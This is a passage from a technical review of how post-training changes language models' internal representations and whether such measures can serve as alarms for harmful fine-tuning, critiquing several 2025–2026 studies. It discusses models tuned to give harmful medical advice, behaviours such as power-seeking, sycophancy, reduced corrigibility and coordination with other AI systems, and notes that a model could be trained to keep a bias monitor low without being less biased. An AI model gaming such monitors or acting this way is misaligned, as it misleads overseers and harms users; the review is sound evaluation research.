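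For p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.200, Bonferroni correction leaves one result significant, Holm two and Benjamini-Hochberg four. Holm is suitable for testing whether a particular concept changed, while Benjamini-Hochberg is suitable for finding candidates that later experiments will check.

Neighbouring layers give similar results, so treating them as separate tests is wasteful. A better test statistic is the largest value over all layers, computed the same way in every permutation. Gröger and colleagues apply each shuffle to all layers at once, which preserves the relationships between them, and *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses the same procedure. In simulations with unrelated models, correcting each pair of layers separately and then taking the highest score still produced false similarity.

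With seven concepts, the Holm correction requires the smallest p-value to be at most 0.05/7, which a rank test can reach only with at least 139 placebos. Nineteen placebos are enough if the researcher only needs to show that at least one concept changed unusually. The researcher puts each concept's changes on a common scale, using the mean and standard deviation over all 20 runs (the real run and the 19 placebos), and then compares the runs by their largest scaled change.

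### Showing that nothing changed

A non-significant result may mean only that the study was too small. In Ciaperoni and colleagues' placebo run, training had no significant effect on how often the model recommended urgent care, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −4.3 to 18.3 percentage points. Their threshold for a meaningful shift was 10 points, so the data don't rule one out.

Equivalence testing starts from the assumption that there is an important change and looks for evidence against it. Before looking at the results, the researcher sets limits on how large a change in either direction would be unimportant, then tests whether the true change falls within them. The usual method is two one-sided tests at the 5 per cent level, which is the same as checking that a 90 per cent confidence interval lies within the limits. If the limits for a separation ratio are 0.9 and 1.1, an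 interval from 0.97 to 1.06 supports equivalence, while an interval from 0.85 to 1.12 supports neither equivalence nor change.

The spread between seeds is a reasonable starting point for the limits, but a change within that spread can still matter if it affects behaviour. A finding of equivalence applies only to the measure and prompts tested. The four-prompt example would pass almost any equivalence test based on CKA, even though the concept had lost its direction.

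### The Geometric Canary

Raju's *The Geometric Canary* (April 2026) makes the most direct claim that a measure of internal change could serve as a routine alarm. Its measure, Shesha, has several versions. The rank-based one described earlier gave an average change of 25.1 per cent across the 23 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, while CKA gave 12.9 per cent. Raju concludes that Shesha detects nearly twice as much change.

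In Raju's noise experiment, adding the same random noise to 16 models gave Shesha values about 1.5 to 1.7 times as high as CKA's at most noise levels. Converting each result to the amount of noise that would produce it gives a fairer comparison. The 25.1 per cent on Shesha corresponds to a noise level of about 0.16 and the 12.9 per cent on CKA to about 0.14, so most of the gap disappears. A difference remains for the Llama models, where 34.0 per cent on Shesha corresponds to 0.19 and 6.5 per cent on CKA to 0.09. Shesha may therefore have detected something in Llama that CKA gave little weight to.

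Rotation cannot account for this, although Raju uses it to explain the gap, because both measures ignore rotations. Small-sample bias cannot account for it either, because Raju used debiased CKA.

The claim of earlier warning has the same problem of scale, because a measure can pass a fixed threshold first simply by giving larger numbers for the same change. Raju added increasing noise to 26 models that turn sentences into vectors, and recorded the noise level at which each measure passed 5 per cent. Shesha passed it before CKA in 19 models and at the same noise level in the other 7. Procrustes passed it earliest, at an average noise level of 0.040, compared with 0.123 for Shesha and 0.136 for CKA.

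Raju counts this sensitivity against Procrustes because it raised more false alarms. In 124 cases where accuracy on a sentiment task fell by less than 1 point, Procrustes raised an alarm in 38.7 per cent and Shesha in 6.5 per cent. (The paper's text gives 44 and 7.3 per cent, with CKA also at 7.3, and doesn't explain the discrepancy.) A higher alarm threshold for Procrustes would reduce its false alarms. Across all possible thresholds, the three measures separated harmful from harmless changes almost equally well, with scores of 0.990 for Shesha, 0.988 for Procrustes and 0.987 for CKA, where 1 is perfect. At a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, Shesha detected 90.2 per cent of harmful changes and Procrustes 85.4 per cent. The smallest sample that fits both percentages is 41 cases, which would make the difference two cases. An alarm may also be correct even when accuracy on one sentiment task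 holds steady.

All the measures predicted degradation about equally well, which is the paper's most informative result. In the 26 sentence models, the rank correlation with lost accuracy was 0.927 for Shesha, 0.937 for CKA and 0.935 for Procrustes. In 15 language models, it was 0.915, 0.912 and 0.903. These results give no reason to prefer Shesha. The correlations are also high in large part because of the experiment's design, in which more noise both changes the activations and lowers accuracy. Ordinary fine-tuning can change activations a great deal while improving accuracy, so the correlations may not hold there.

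The paper also uses labelled versions of Shesha to predict how easily adding a direction to a model's output vectors disrupts a classifier. The correlations were 0.89 to 0.97, compared with 0.89 to 0.95 for a standard measure of class separation. Shesha still had some predictive value after Raju controlled for separation. The unlabelled version, which needs no named task, had a correlation of only about 0.10 on real film reviews.

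The comparison of the 23 pairs has no seed replicates and no placebo fine-tunes, so it can't show how much of the 25.1 per cent comes from instruction tuning and how much from further training in general. Raju applied chat templates "where available", so in any pair where only the tuned model had one, the measured change also includes the effect of the template.

One pair is accidentally a comparison of two base models, because the supposed tuned version of Pythia-1B was pretrained separately on deduplicated data and neither model had any instruction tuning. Shesha measured a difference of 10.6 per cent between them, compared with 10.9 per cent for Qwen2-0.5B and 10.3 per cent for BLOOM-1.1B, which are genuine pairs of base and tuned models.

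## Testing whether the measure tracks behaviour

A representation change can exceed sampling error, seed variation and routine drift without affecting the model's behaviour. Evidence linking internal change to behaviour varies in strength. A correlation means that models with larger internal changes also tend to have larger changes in behaviour. A prediction requires fixing the measure and its cutoff, applying them to a new model, and only then testing that model's behaviour. A causal claim requires altering the activations and checking whether the behaviour changes.

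Suppose a model's separation ratio for refusal falls to 0.87 after fine-tuning. If lower ratios went with fewer refusals in 20 earlier models, the ratio correlates with behaviour. If a developer can use those 20 models to estimate the new model's refusal rate before testing it, the ratio predicts behaviour. If moving the two groups of activations apart again brings the refusals back, the lost separation was at least part of the cause. Prediction is enough for a warning system, since a sign of trouble can be reliable without causing it, but repairing a model by editing its activations depends on causation.

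### Correlations for seven concepts

Elcock and colleagues looked for correlations between the separation ratio and behaviour. They trained their four models (Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, all instruction-tuned) on mathematics or programming problems, using either SFT or RLVR. For two of the models, they also report results for SFT with a penalty for departing from the reference model's output probabilities:

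$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{SFT}}+\beta\,\mathbb E_x\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{tuned}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

Here $\pi$ is a model's probabilities for the next token, $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence between the two models, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The tests covered 15 dimensions of behaviour in six areas: safety, factuality, stability of opinions, social harm, controllability and instruction following. SFT changed the scores by an average of 5.0 percentage points and RLVR by 1.5. In an equivalence test with limits of ±5 points, 18 of the 60 combinations of model and behaviour had shifted after SFT, compared with 3 after RLVR. About half of the SFT changes were improvements. The penalty reduced the average change from 4.7 points to 2.3 at its strongest setting, and it removed improvements as well as damage.

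Part of the gap between the methods may come from the training settings. SFT used two to four times RLVR's learning rate and about twice as many updates, and RLVR included a small KL penalty. Each combination of model, method and dataset was run with only one seed.

Inside the models, SFT brought the positive and negative examples closer together for several concepts, including refusal and power-seeking, while RLVR left most distances almost unchanged. Elcock and colleagues then correlated the change in separation with the change in behaviour:

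| Concept | Correlation | 95 per cent interval | Error remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | −0.95 | −0.98 to −0.88 | 31 per cent |
| Refusal | 0.81 | 0.54 to 0.92 | 59 per cent |
| Self-awareness | 0.81 | 0.60 to 0.93 | 59 per cent |
| Sycophancy | −0.78 | −0.91 to −0.49 | 63 per cent |
| Stereotypes | 0.69 | 0.38 to 0.88 | 72 per cent |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 0.65 | 0.29 to 0.85 | 76 per cent |
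| Coordination with other AI systems | 0.57 | 0.19 to 0.82 | 82 per cent |

The last column, $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, is the typical error when estimating behaviour from the ratio, divided by the error from always guessing the average. All seven correlations are significant after Holm's correction, but for coordination, using the ratio would reduce the error by only 18 per cent.

The result for power-seeking is the strongest, but it may also be the easiest to obtain. In the behavioural test, the model chooses between two written options, and the examples that define the concept direction also contrast power-seeking choices with neutral ones. If the test questions are similar to those examples, the correlation mostly relates activations on one kind of question to answers on the same kind, and it provides little evidence of how the model behaves when it writes freely or carries out a task.

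**Dependent checkpoints.** The widths of the intervals imply about 20 data points per concept. Four models, two subjects and two methods give only 16 final models, so some of the points are probably intermediate checkpoints or versions trained with the penalty. Checkpoints from the same run share data, a seed and much of their training, but the formula for the intervals treats every point as independent. If the 20 points were equivalent to only eight independent ones, one for each combination of model and subject, the interval for coordination would run from −0.23 to 0.91 and the one for refusal from 0.25 to 0.96. The interval for power-seeking would still be well below zero, from −0.99 to −0.74.

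The choice of training method could also produce a correlation by itself. For example, four RLVR runs might average no change in either the ratio or the behaviour, while four SFT runs average a fall of 0.10 in the ratio and 10 points in the behaviour. If each run differs from its group's average by 0.02 and 2 points, with one run for each combination of signs, the two changes are uncorrelated within each group. Across all eight runs, however, their correlation is 0.86. Calculating the correlation among SFT runs alone would test whether the ratio helps predict behaviour when the developer already knows the training method.

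The KL penalty results help a little because they vary the amount of change within one method. In Qwen2.5-3B trained on mathematics, the separation ratio for refusal rose from 0.87 to 0.92 as the penalty became stronger, and behaviour generally moved back towards the reference model too. But the penalty acts on the output probabilities, and training satisfies it by changing the weights less, so behaviour and activations would both stay closer to the reference even if this separation had no role in refusal.

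A lower ratio went with a lower behavioural score for refusal, but with a higher score for sycophancy and power-seeking. The ratio depends only on the length of the difference between the two means, so swapping the positive and negative examples would reverse the direction without changing the ratio. Elcock and colleagues suggest that the direction for sycophancy and power-seeking may represent the absence of the behaviour, but this can't explain why the relationship is reversed for those concepts.

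They also suggest that the behavioural scores may be reversed. In their tests, lower scores are better for sycophancy, power-seeking, coordination and corrigibility, but the correlations are negative for the first two and positive for the last two. Reversing all four scores wouldn't make the signs agree, so an auditor would have to learn the sign for each concept from one set of models and confirm it on another.

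During SFT, some behaviours, including sycophancy in one example, worsened early and then partly recovered, while the distance from the reference model's representations kept growing. Elcock and colleagues don't define this distance or give its values, but a simple example shows how this can happen. If a model moves from (0, 0) to (3, 4) and then to (1, 8), and only the first coordinate affects sycophancy, the behaviour gets worse and then mostly recovers, while the distance from the start rises from 5 to about 8.1. Total distance combines movement in every direction, so it can't be used to tell when a particular behaviour has recovered.

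### A signed measure of bias

A measure with a direction built in avoids some of this ambiguity. Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States*, measure whether sentences about a social group have moved towards positive or negative descriptions of people. They represent each sentence $x$ by how similar its activation is to those of 1,000 fixed anchor sentences:

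$$r(x)=\big(\cos(e(x),e(a_1)),\ldots,\cos(e(x),e(a_{1000}))\big),$$

where $e(x)$ is the final layer's activation averaged over the sentence's tokens. Both models process the same anchors, so their lists of similarities are comparable without a fitted rotation.

The bias score $B$ is the group's average distance from the negative descriptions minus its average distance from the positive ones. If these distances are 5 and 4 in the reference model, $B$ is 1. If they are 4.6 and 4.2 after fine-tuning, $B$ is 0.4 and the shift, $\Delta B$, is −0.6. A negative shift means the group has moved towards the negative descriptions.

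To create models with different amounts of bias, Jeliński and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of each model on harmful examples and another on harmless ones. They then mixed the two copies' weights in five proportions, which gave seven checkpoints from harmless to harmful. They did this with full fine-tuning and with LoRA, and compared $\Delta B$ with three tests of the models' outputs. The correlations should be negative if the measure works:

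| Test | Training | Mistral | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix (harmful answers) | full | −0.67 | −0.68 | −0.37 |
| | LoRA | −0.61 | −0.65 | −0.04 |
| DecodingTrust (agreeing with stereotypes) | full | −0.82 | −0.84 | −0.34 |
| | LoRA | −0.77 | −0.75 | −0.14 |
| ToxiGen (toxic text) | full | −0.19 | −0.62 | −0.31 |
| | LoRA | −0.43 | −0.50 | −0.25 |

Fifteen of the 18 correlations are significant. Their average strength is 0.54 under full fine-tuning and 0.46 under LoRA. Jeliński and colleagues suggest that low-rank updates limit how far the activations can move, leaving a smaller shift to measure. However, nearly all of the decline comes from Gemma. Without it, the averages are 0.64 and 0.62. Gemma's results are also weak under full fine-tuning, which the researchers tentatively attribute to its smaller size (4 billion parameters).

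The evidence is again weaker than the number of data points suggests. The ToxiGen test covers nine social groups, so seven checkpoints give 63 points for each correlation, but these points come from only two training runs. As the share of the harmful model in the mixture grows, almost anything that differs between the two copies will change fairly steadily. Bias and $\Delta B$ would therefore tend to change together even if they were largely unrelated.

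A comparison with CKA gives better evidence that the direction of the shift matters. Both measures were scored on how well they separated checkpoints with increased bias from the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On Llama, $\Delta B$ scored higher than CKA on both WildGuardMix, where CKA scored 0.864, and DecodingTrust, where it scored 0.753. Across all models and tests, $\Delta B$ scored between 0.65 and 0.99. These scores average over every possible cutoff, so they don't show how well a cutoff chosen in advance would work on a new model.

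The method takes about 3 minutes per model, while the output tests take 9 to 156 minutes, so it is attractive for screening many checkpoints. But Jeliński and colleagues caution that a small $\Delta B$ isn't evidence of safety, and that developers could train a model to keep $\Delta B$ small without making its answers less biased. They also note that earlier research found no reliable correlation between bias in word vectors and bias in the systems that use them.

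### Similar change, different results

*Geometric Drift Metrics are Insufficient* (Tonmoy, 2026) tested whether the amount of internal change determines its effect, in which case two fine-tunes with equally large changes would do equal damage. The test used E5, a model that turns text into vectors for search. Search results depend directly on the distances between these vectors, so a measure of those distances should be more likely to track behaviour here than in a chat model.

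Contrastive training teaches the model to place a question near the passage that answers it, which is close to how E5 was originally trained. Masked-word training teaches it to guess words hidden from a text. Tonmoy applied both, and also added random noise to the weights without any training. For each result, Tonmoy calculated CKA and the share of each text's ten nearest neighbours that stayed the same. MS MARCO and NFCorpus are search benchmarks, and the changes are in percentage points:

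| Change to the model | Neighbours kept | CKA | MS MARCO | NFCorpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, LoRA | 60 per cent | 0.884 | −2.1 | −1.4 |
| Contrastive, all weights | 57 per cent | 0.854 | −2.8 | −1.6 |
| Random noise | 57 per cent | 0.880 | −1.3 | −6.6 |
| Masked words, Wikipedia text | 48 per cent | 0.820 | −9.7 | −11.8 |
| Masked words, MS MARCO text | 43 per cent | 0.807 | −10.2 | −12.7 |

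Contrastive training lowered scores by no more than the uncertainty in the original model's scores, while masked-word training lowered them by up to 12.7 points. The text used for masked-word training made little difference, a possibility Tonmoy had allowed for in a preregistered test, so the training objective seems to be responsible for the larger drop.

The internal changes are only roughly similar, although Tonmoy describes them as matched. Models that kept fewer neighbours also tended to lose more performance, with a rank correlation of 0.9 on each benchmark. The best match is between noise and contrastive training of all the weights, which both kept 57 per cent of neighbours. Noise lost 6.6 points on NFCorpus and contrastive training lost 1.6, so the gap with the same share of neighbours kept is 5 points. Testing an earlier masked-word checkpoint that still kept 57 per cent would show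 whether the gap can be larger.

A second experiment on BERT gives stronger evidence against the idea that the amount of change predicts its effect. BERT learned to guess masked words in pretraining, so further training on that task changed it little. It kept 84 per cent of its neighbours and gained 1.2 points on NFCorpus. Contrastive training kept only 32 per cent of the neighbours and raised the score by 16 points. The larger change helped BERT more, whereas the largest changes to E5 did the most harm. An unsigned measure can't distinguish helpful changes from harmful ones without a behavioural test or information about the training objective.

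Tonmoy also found that a poorly trained probe can create a false trend. A probe fitted to 2,000 examples classified customers' banking questions with 63.5 per cent accuracy, while one fitted to 10,000 examples, with better-chosen settings, reached 92 per cent on the same activations. The better probe's accuracy stayed at about 93 per cent throughout contrastive training, while the weaker probe's rose to about 78 per cent, which could be mistaken for a large improvement in the representation.

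### Reorganisation without refusals

*Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues, 2026) found internal change where a behavioural test showed almost none. Persistent homology treats a set of activations as a cloud of points and describes the cloud's shape. It joins all points closer than a certain distance, gradually increases that distance, and records when clusters merge and when loops appear and fill in.

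The researchers used LoRA to fine-tune four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on answers that people had preferred for being helpful, harmless or both. The shape of the activations changed fastest at the beginning of training and then stabilised. Throughout training, the three base models refused 2 to 3 per cent of harmful requests. Phi-3, which was already instruction-tuned, reached refusal rates of 8 to 40 per cent, depending on the data.

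These results show that a large change in shape needn't affect refusals. But the base models' next-token probabilities did change, so the results don't show an internal change with no effect on outputs. The refusal test was also coarse. It used short answers and only 60 prompts, so a rate of 2 to 3 per cent is one or two refusals.

The early burst of change also looks much like routine drift. In three models trained with three seeds each, the burst did not differ significantly between helpful, harmless and mixed data, with p-values from 0.92 to 0.998. If it doesn't depend on the content of the training data, there is little reason to expect it to track a particular behaviour.

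Malhotra and colleagues also compared when the shape of the activations and the output probabilities changed fastest. In nine runs across three models, the activations changed fastest at the same checkpoint as the output probabilities in four runs and one checkpoint earlier in the other five. Checkpoints were five training steps apart, so one checkpoint was the smallest lead the experiment could detect. This is weak evidence that the measure can give early warning, particularly since the comparison was with output probabilities, which a developer can monitor without looking inside the model.

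### Changing the activations

Ciaperoni and colleagues went beyond correlation by replacing activations and observing the effect on medical advice. Their method, activation patching, runs one model but replaces its activations at a chosen layer with those of another. The main experiment used the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 24 layers, and proceeded as follows:

1. They used LoRA to fine-tune one copy on harmful medical advice, which played down symptoms and discouraged people from getting help in time. A placebo copy had the same LoRA settings but learned from correct advice.
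2. They gave each model 93 descriptions of urgent medical situations and searched the answers for phrases recommending urgent care.
3. They used 150 medical prompts to compare the reference and harmful models with linear CKA at every layer. The early layers were similar, and the difference was largest at the third-to-last layer.
4. They ran the harmful model with the reference model's activations at that layer, replacing them at each step as the model wrote its answer.
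5. They reversed the patch, putting the harmful model's activations into the reference model.
6. As controls, they patched the third layer of the harmful model and the third-to-last layer of the placebo.

The percentages correspond to these numbers of answers:

| Model | Patch | Answers recommending urgent care |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | none | 27 of 93 (29.0 per cent) |
| Harmful | none | 10 of 93 (10.8 per cent) |
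| Placebo | none | 34 of 93 (36.6 per cent) |
| Harmful | third-to-last layer, from the reference | 21 of 93 (22.6 per cent) |
| Harmful | third layer, from the reference | 7 of 93 (7.5 per cent) |
| Reference | third-to-last layer, from the harmful model | 10 of 93 (10.8 per cent) |
| Placebo | third-to-last layer, from the reference | 26 of 93 (28.0 per cent) |

Patching the reference model's activations into the harmful model at the third-to-last layer raised the harmful model's recommendation rate by 11.8 points (95 per cent interval 2.2 to 20.4), restoring 11 of the 17 lost recommendations. The reverse patch lowered the reference model's rate by 18.3 points, which equals the original fall. This is good evidence that the activations at this layer carry the change in behaviour. The harmful model's rate was also 25.8 points below the placebo's, so medical fine-tuning in general doesn't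 explain the fall.

The evidence that this layer is special is much weaker. The residual stream carries everything the earlier layers have computed, so a patch that covers every token effectively takes the first 22 layers from the reference model and only the last two from the harmful one. Recovery would then be likely whichever of the earlier layers training had changed. A patch at the third layer leaves 21 later layers that can reintroduce the harmful behaviour, so its failure is also expected. Patching every layer in turn and looking for a sudden jump in recovery would be more informative.

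The placebo result fits this explanation. The patch lowered the placebo's rate from 36.6 to 28.0 per cent, almost exactly the reference model's rate. That fall wasn't statistically significant, but it is what we would expect if the patch simply made any tuned model behave like the reference. Ciaperoni and colleagues instead take the absence of an increase as evidence that the patch acts specifically on the harmful change.

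The paper gives the CKA profile only for the harmful model, but the placebo's profile would help show whether the changes are specific to harmful advice. If fine-tuning on correct medical advice also changed the third-to-last layer most, the harmful model's profile would only show where this kind of fine-tuning usually acts. The high agreement between seeds can't rule this out, because routine drift can be just as repeatable.

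Another test in the same paper shows why a placebo is needed. Adding the words "but it's probably something serious" to a prompt made the reference version of Llama 3.1 8B recommend urgent care more often, but had almost no effect on the version trained on harmful medical advice. A placebo trained on creative writing showed no significant increase either, and the responses of the two tuned models were statistically indistinguishable. The results therefore don't show that training on harmful advice in particular removed the model's sensitivity to warnings.

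CKA was also an unreliable way to choose the layer in larger models. In Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-14B, linear CKA was lowest at the final layer, where a patch only reproduces the reference model's output. The researchers switched to a version that first gives every coordinate the same variance. In Llama, this version selected layer 13 of 32. In Qwen3-4B, patching the layer it selected produced some garbled answers, so they used the next-best one. In Qwen2.5-14B, it selected the final layer again, so they used the third-to-last, as in the small model. Patching made the answers safer in all three models, but only the Llama patch used the layer that the modified CKA ranked first.

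Steering can test a narrower claim, because it alters only one direction. Ciaperoni and colleagues trained a linear probe to distinguish the two models' answers and subtracted its direction $\hat w$ from the harmful model's activations as it wrote:

$$h'=h-\alpha\hat w,\qquad \alpha=15 .$$

They report that the advice became safer, but they give example answers rather than a new rate of urgent-care recommendations. A convincing test would measure that rate for several values of $\alpha$ and for random directions of the same length. It would also check the model's other abilities, because a large enough push in almost any direction can change what a model writes.

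### What a validated measure must have shown

None of these studies tests a fixed measure on new models, which is what a developer or regulator would need before relying on it. For a stated behaviour and kind of training, validation would require the following:

1. **A rule fixed in advance.** The researchers choose the layer, the sign and the cutoff on one set of models, then test them on models from other families.
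2. **Independent training runs.** Many checkpoints or mixtures from a few runs aren't enough. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a measure detects at least 90 per cent of harmful updates, it would have to detect 29 independent ones without missing any.
3. **Placebo values for the measure itself.** The measure has to respond less to harmless training of the same kind, and its false alarm rate has to be known.
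4. **Better predictions than simpler information gives.** The comparison should include the training method, the learning rate, the number of updates and the change in output probabilities.
5. **Unplanned failures.** The test set should include side effects of ordinary training as well as models that researchers deliberately made harmful.
6. **A lead in time, if the claim is early warning.** The measure has to cross its cutoff before a sensitive behavioural test detects the problem, and by more than the gap between checkpoints.
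7. **A selective intervention, if the claim is causal.** Restoring only the measured property should restore the behaviour, reversing the change should remove it, and equally large changes elsewhere should do neither.

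## What has been measured for different kinds of training

Researchers have measured representation change for all the main kinds of post-training, but with different measures, layers and inputs, so developers can compare a new result directly only with results from the same set-up. They can still use other studies to check whether a change went in the usual direction and affected the usual layers.

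### Supervised fine-tuning

Li and colleagues tracked Tülu 3.1 8B through its whole post-training, which starts from Llama 3.1 8B and consists of SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. They measured RankMe at the last layer and last token. RankMe rose steadily during SFT, meaning the activations spread over more directions. It rose again during DPO and fell during RLVR. During pretraining of the OLMo 2 and Pythia models, RankMe first dropped, then grew two- to threefold, then fell again.

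The effect of SFT also depends on the reference model. When OLMo 2 1B was fine-tuned from different points in its pretraining, the models started from later checkpoints fitted the training dialogues better but did no better on a different instruction dataset.

Training can widen the spread of activations without moving where a model holds facts. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for these places by patching activations from true statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", into false ones, such as "The city of Seattle is in France". They counted a layer and token position as important if patching there made the model answer "TRUE", and mapped the important positions for each model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the base model's map correlated at 0.98 to 1.00 with the maps of an SFT version and the fully post-trained version, across seven sets of statements.

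Some of this agreement comes from the experiment's design. The paired statements differ only in their subject, so in any model the information has to enter at the subject and reach the last token. Du and colleagues also set the lower half of each map's range to zero, which hides differences at places with low values. Even so, the maps differed by up to 0.5 at individual places, on a scale from 0 to 1.

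Activations patched from the base model into the post-trained model almost always worked, but patching in the other direction often failed. Post-training seems to have kept the old representations of facts usable and added new ones that the base model can't use.

The direction that separates true from false statements was also very similar in the base and post-trained models, and the base model's direction could steer the post-trained one. This agrees with Laubrock's probing results for negated statements. Du and colleagues also compared entropy neurons, which affect how confident a model is without favouring particular words. These were largely the same before and after post-training, so they can't explain why post-trained models differ from base models in confidence.

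### Preference training

Das, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *SPINAL*, seem to contradict the finding that DPO spreads activations out. They compared base and DPO-trained versions of models from five families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen, and report that DPO contracts the representation in roughly the last ten layers. Their evidence is a rise in an exponent $\alpha$, which describes how fast the singular values $\sigma_k$ of the activations shrink. (A singular value is proportional to the standard deviation along one principal component.)

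The paper defines this exponent in two incompatible ways:

$$\alpha=-\frac{d\log\sigma_k}{d\log k}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \sigma_k\approx C\,k^{-1/\alpha}.$$

If the singular values are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, $\alpha$ is 1 under both definitions. If training makes them shrink faster, to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, $\alpha$ rises to 2 under the first definition but falls to 0.5 under the second. A rise in $\alpha$ therefore means contraction under the first definition and expansion under the second. The paper's description of how it estimated $\alpha$ uses the second definition, which would make its result agree with that of Li and colleagues.

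Even with the sign settled, the two studies' results may still differ because their methods do. Das and colleagues averaged over all tokens in each of 64 prompts, and the resulting 64 vectors can span at most 63 directions after centring. Li and colleagues used only the last token and say that their measures need about 10,000 samples.

Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) compare a broader set of methods in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*. They used LoRA to train three existing assistant models further, separately with each of six methods. DPO and SimPO learn from pairs of answers, but SimPO doesn't need DPO's frozen reference copy of the model. ORPO is ordinary SFT with an added comparison of answers. KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad. PPO and GRPO are reinforcement learning methods, here applied to general preferences instead of checkable problems.

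They then trained a linear probe to tell preferred answers from rejected ones. The table gives its accuracy, in per cent, at each model's best layer:

| Training | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B | SmolLM3 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 84.4 | 89.0 | 76.6 |
| PPO | 84.7 | 89.0 | 76.6 |
| SimPO | 84.6 | 89.1 | 76.6 |
| DPO | 80.3 | 84.7 | 76.7 |
| ORPO | 78.6 | 85.4 | 76.9 |
| GRPO | 94.6 | 94.8 | 81.8 |
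| KTO | 95.8 | 97.0 | 92.2 |

DPO and ORPO made preferences harder to separate in Llama and Qwen but not in SmolLM3, while KTO made them much easier to separate in all three.

The KTO result may be partly due to the test data. Sinha and colleagues took the probe's examples from each method's version of the dataset. KTO's version has separate answers instead of matched pairs, and the separate answers may be easier to tell apart. Running the reference models on KTO's version would show how much of the gain comes from the data. The test data is less likely to explain GRPO's gain, because PPO used the same version as GRPO and showed no gain.

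ORPO's learning rate, ten times that of DPO, SimPO and KTO, is another likely explanation for its result. ORPO training damaged two of the models. Llama's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, fell from 6.33 to 2.12, and Qwen's fell from 7.35 to 5.41. A model damaged this way might lose this separation under any training objective. DPO and SimPO are the fairest comparison because they used the same dataset and learning rate. DPO lowered accuracy by about 4 points in two models, while SimPO left it unchanged.

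Sinha and colleagues used crosscoders to explain these differences and concluded that DPO rotates shared features while ORPO weakens them. But their cutoffs were very loose. In 17 of the 18 comparisons, they counted a feature as specific to the tuned model whenever its decoder vector for that model was longer than its decoder vector for the other model. They also trained the crosscoders at different layers for different methods. Both problems make their explanation much less secure than the probe results.

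DPO can spread activations out and still make preferences harder to separate. For example, if preferred and rejected answers lie at 3 and −3 along one direction (a variance of 9) and an unrelated feature has a variance of 1 along another, RankMe is 1.38. If training moves the two groups to 2 and −2 and raises the unrelated variance to 4, RankMe rises to 2 while the distance between the groups falls from 6 to 4. The two studies measured different things, so their results on DPO are compatible.

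### Reinforcement learning

RLVR was the only stage of Tülu's post-training that compressed the representation. Li and colleagues connect this to a narrower range of answers. On competition mathematics, 2,400 steps of RLVR made the model more likely to solve a problem at least once in 16 attempts, but less likely to do so in 256. Li and colleagues suggest that compression limits exploration, but acknowledge their evidence is correlational. RLVR also came last in a single sequence of stages, so the result doesn't show that RLVR would compress a base model or one that had skipped DPO.

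Most individual concepts barely move during RLVR, at least in a short run. Tang and colleagues tracked their 18 mathematical concepts at five layers over 750 training steps, and only a few of the 90 combinations narrowed or changed in length. The clearest case was "minute", whose span narrowed by about 0.12 at layer 27, late in training. Because this was the most striking of 90 results, it is more a reason for a follow-up test than an established effect.

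They also trained Qwen2-VL, an image-and-text model, with PPO on questions about pictures. Here the spans hardly changed. The concepts' axes turned by a cosine distance of about 0.026, or 13 degrees, almost entirely in the final layer. That is less than twice the difference they found between two samples of the same concept in one model. The range of activation lengths in the final layer shrank within the first 50 steps and then stabilized, while the axes kept turning.

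For comparison, when Tang and colleagues pretrained an image model from scratch, axes turned substantially at every layer they tested, and the average span in the final layer fell from about 0.61 to 0.28. The narrowing of "minute" was about a third as large and affected one concept.

Elcock and colleagues also found little change in concept separations under RLVR. These results are compatible with the fall in RankMe, because the representations of eighteen mathematical concepts can change little while activations on general text become more concentrated. But the effects may be small partly because Elcock and colleagues used a low learning rate and Tang and colleagues used a very short training run.

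### Refusal and harmfulness

Post-training changed models' representation of refusal more than their representation of truthfulness. Du and colleagues computed refusal directions in base and post-trained models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families, and found that the direction differed between a base model and its post-trained version. The post-trained model's direction worked in the base model, but the base model's direction had only a limited effect in the post-trained model.

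One explanation is that the two directions represent different things. Base models have had little training in refusing, so a contrast between harmful and harmless requests may mostly pick up the topic. In a post-trained model, the same contrast also picks up the decision to refuse. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, which supports this explanation. But training doesn't always replace a base model's direction, as the backtracking direction shows.

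Maruyama and Pace tracked the harmfulness direction through 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, from the start of pretraining to the finished assistant. This is an exploratory post that the online forum LessWrong automatically rejected, so it deserves more caution than the other studies. For each of seven kinds of harm, such as violence and privacy violation, they computed the difference between the mean layer-15 activations for harmful and harmless prompts.

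The directions fell into three groups of similar directions, from early and middle pretraining, from late pretraining through the base model, and from post-training. One of the sharpest changes came between the base model and SFT, while DPO and the final stage changed the direction little. Steering the finished assistant with directions from late pretraining had modest effects, and directions from any post-trained checkpoint worked much better. This agrees with the limited forward transfer that Du and colleagues found.

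The break may not be specific to harmfulness. All seven directions turned at the same points and mostly kept their angles to one another, as they would if the whole residual stream had rotated. Rotation can't explain everything, because the directions for privacy violation and hate speech moved closer to the general harm direction during SFT. Fitting a rotation on unrelated text, correcting for it, and comparing the directions again would show how much of the break remains.

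Maruyama and Pace's directions also partly reflect the vocabulary of the prompts. The score for each direction was how often it ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. Scores were already about 0.9 at the earliest checkpoints, including one near random initial weights, when the model could not have learned what harm is. Rewriting the test prompts in different words cut these early scores to between 0.6 and 0.8. Du and colleagues took their harmless prompts from the same dataset, Alpaca, so their refusal directions may have the same problem.

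### Which layers change most

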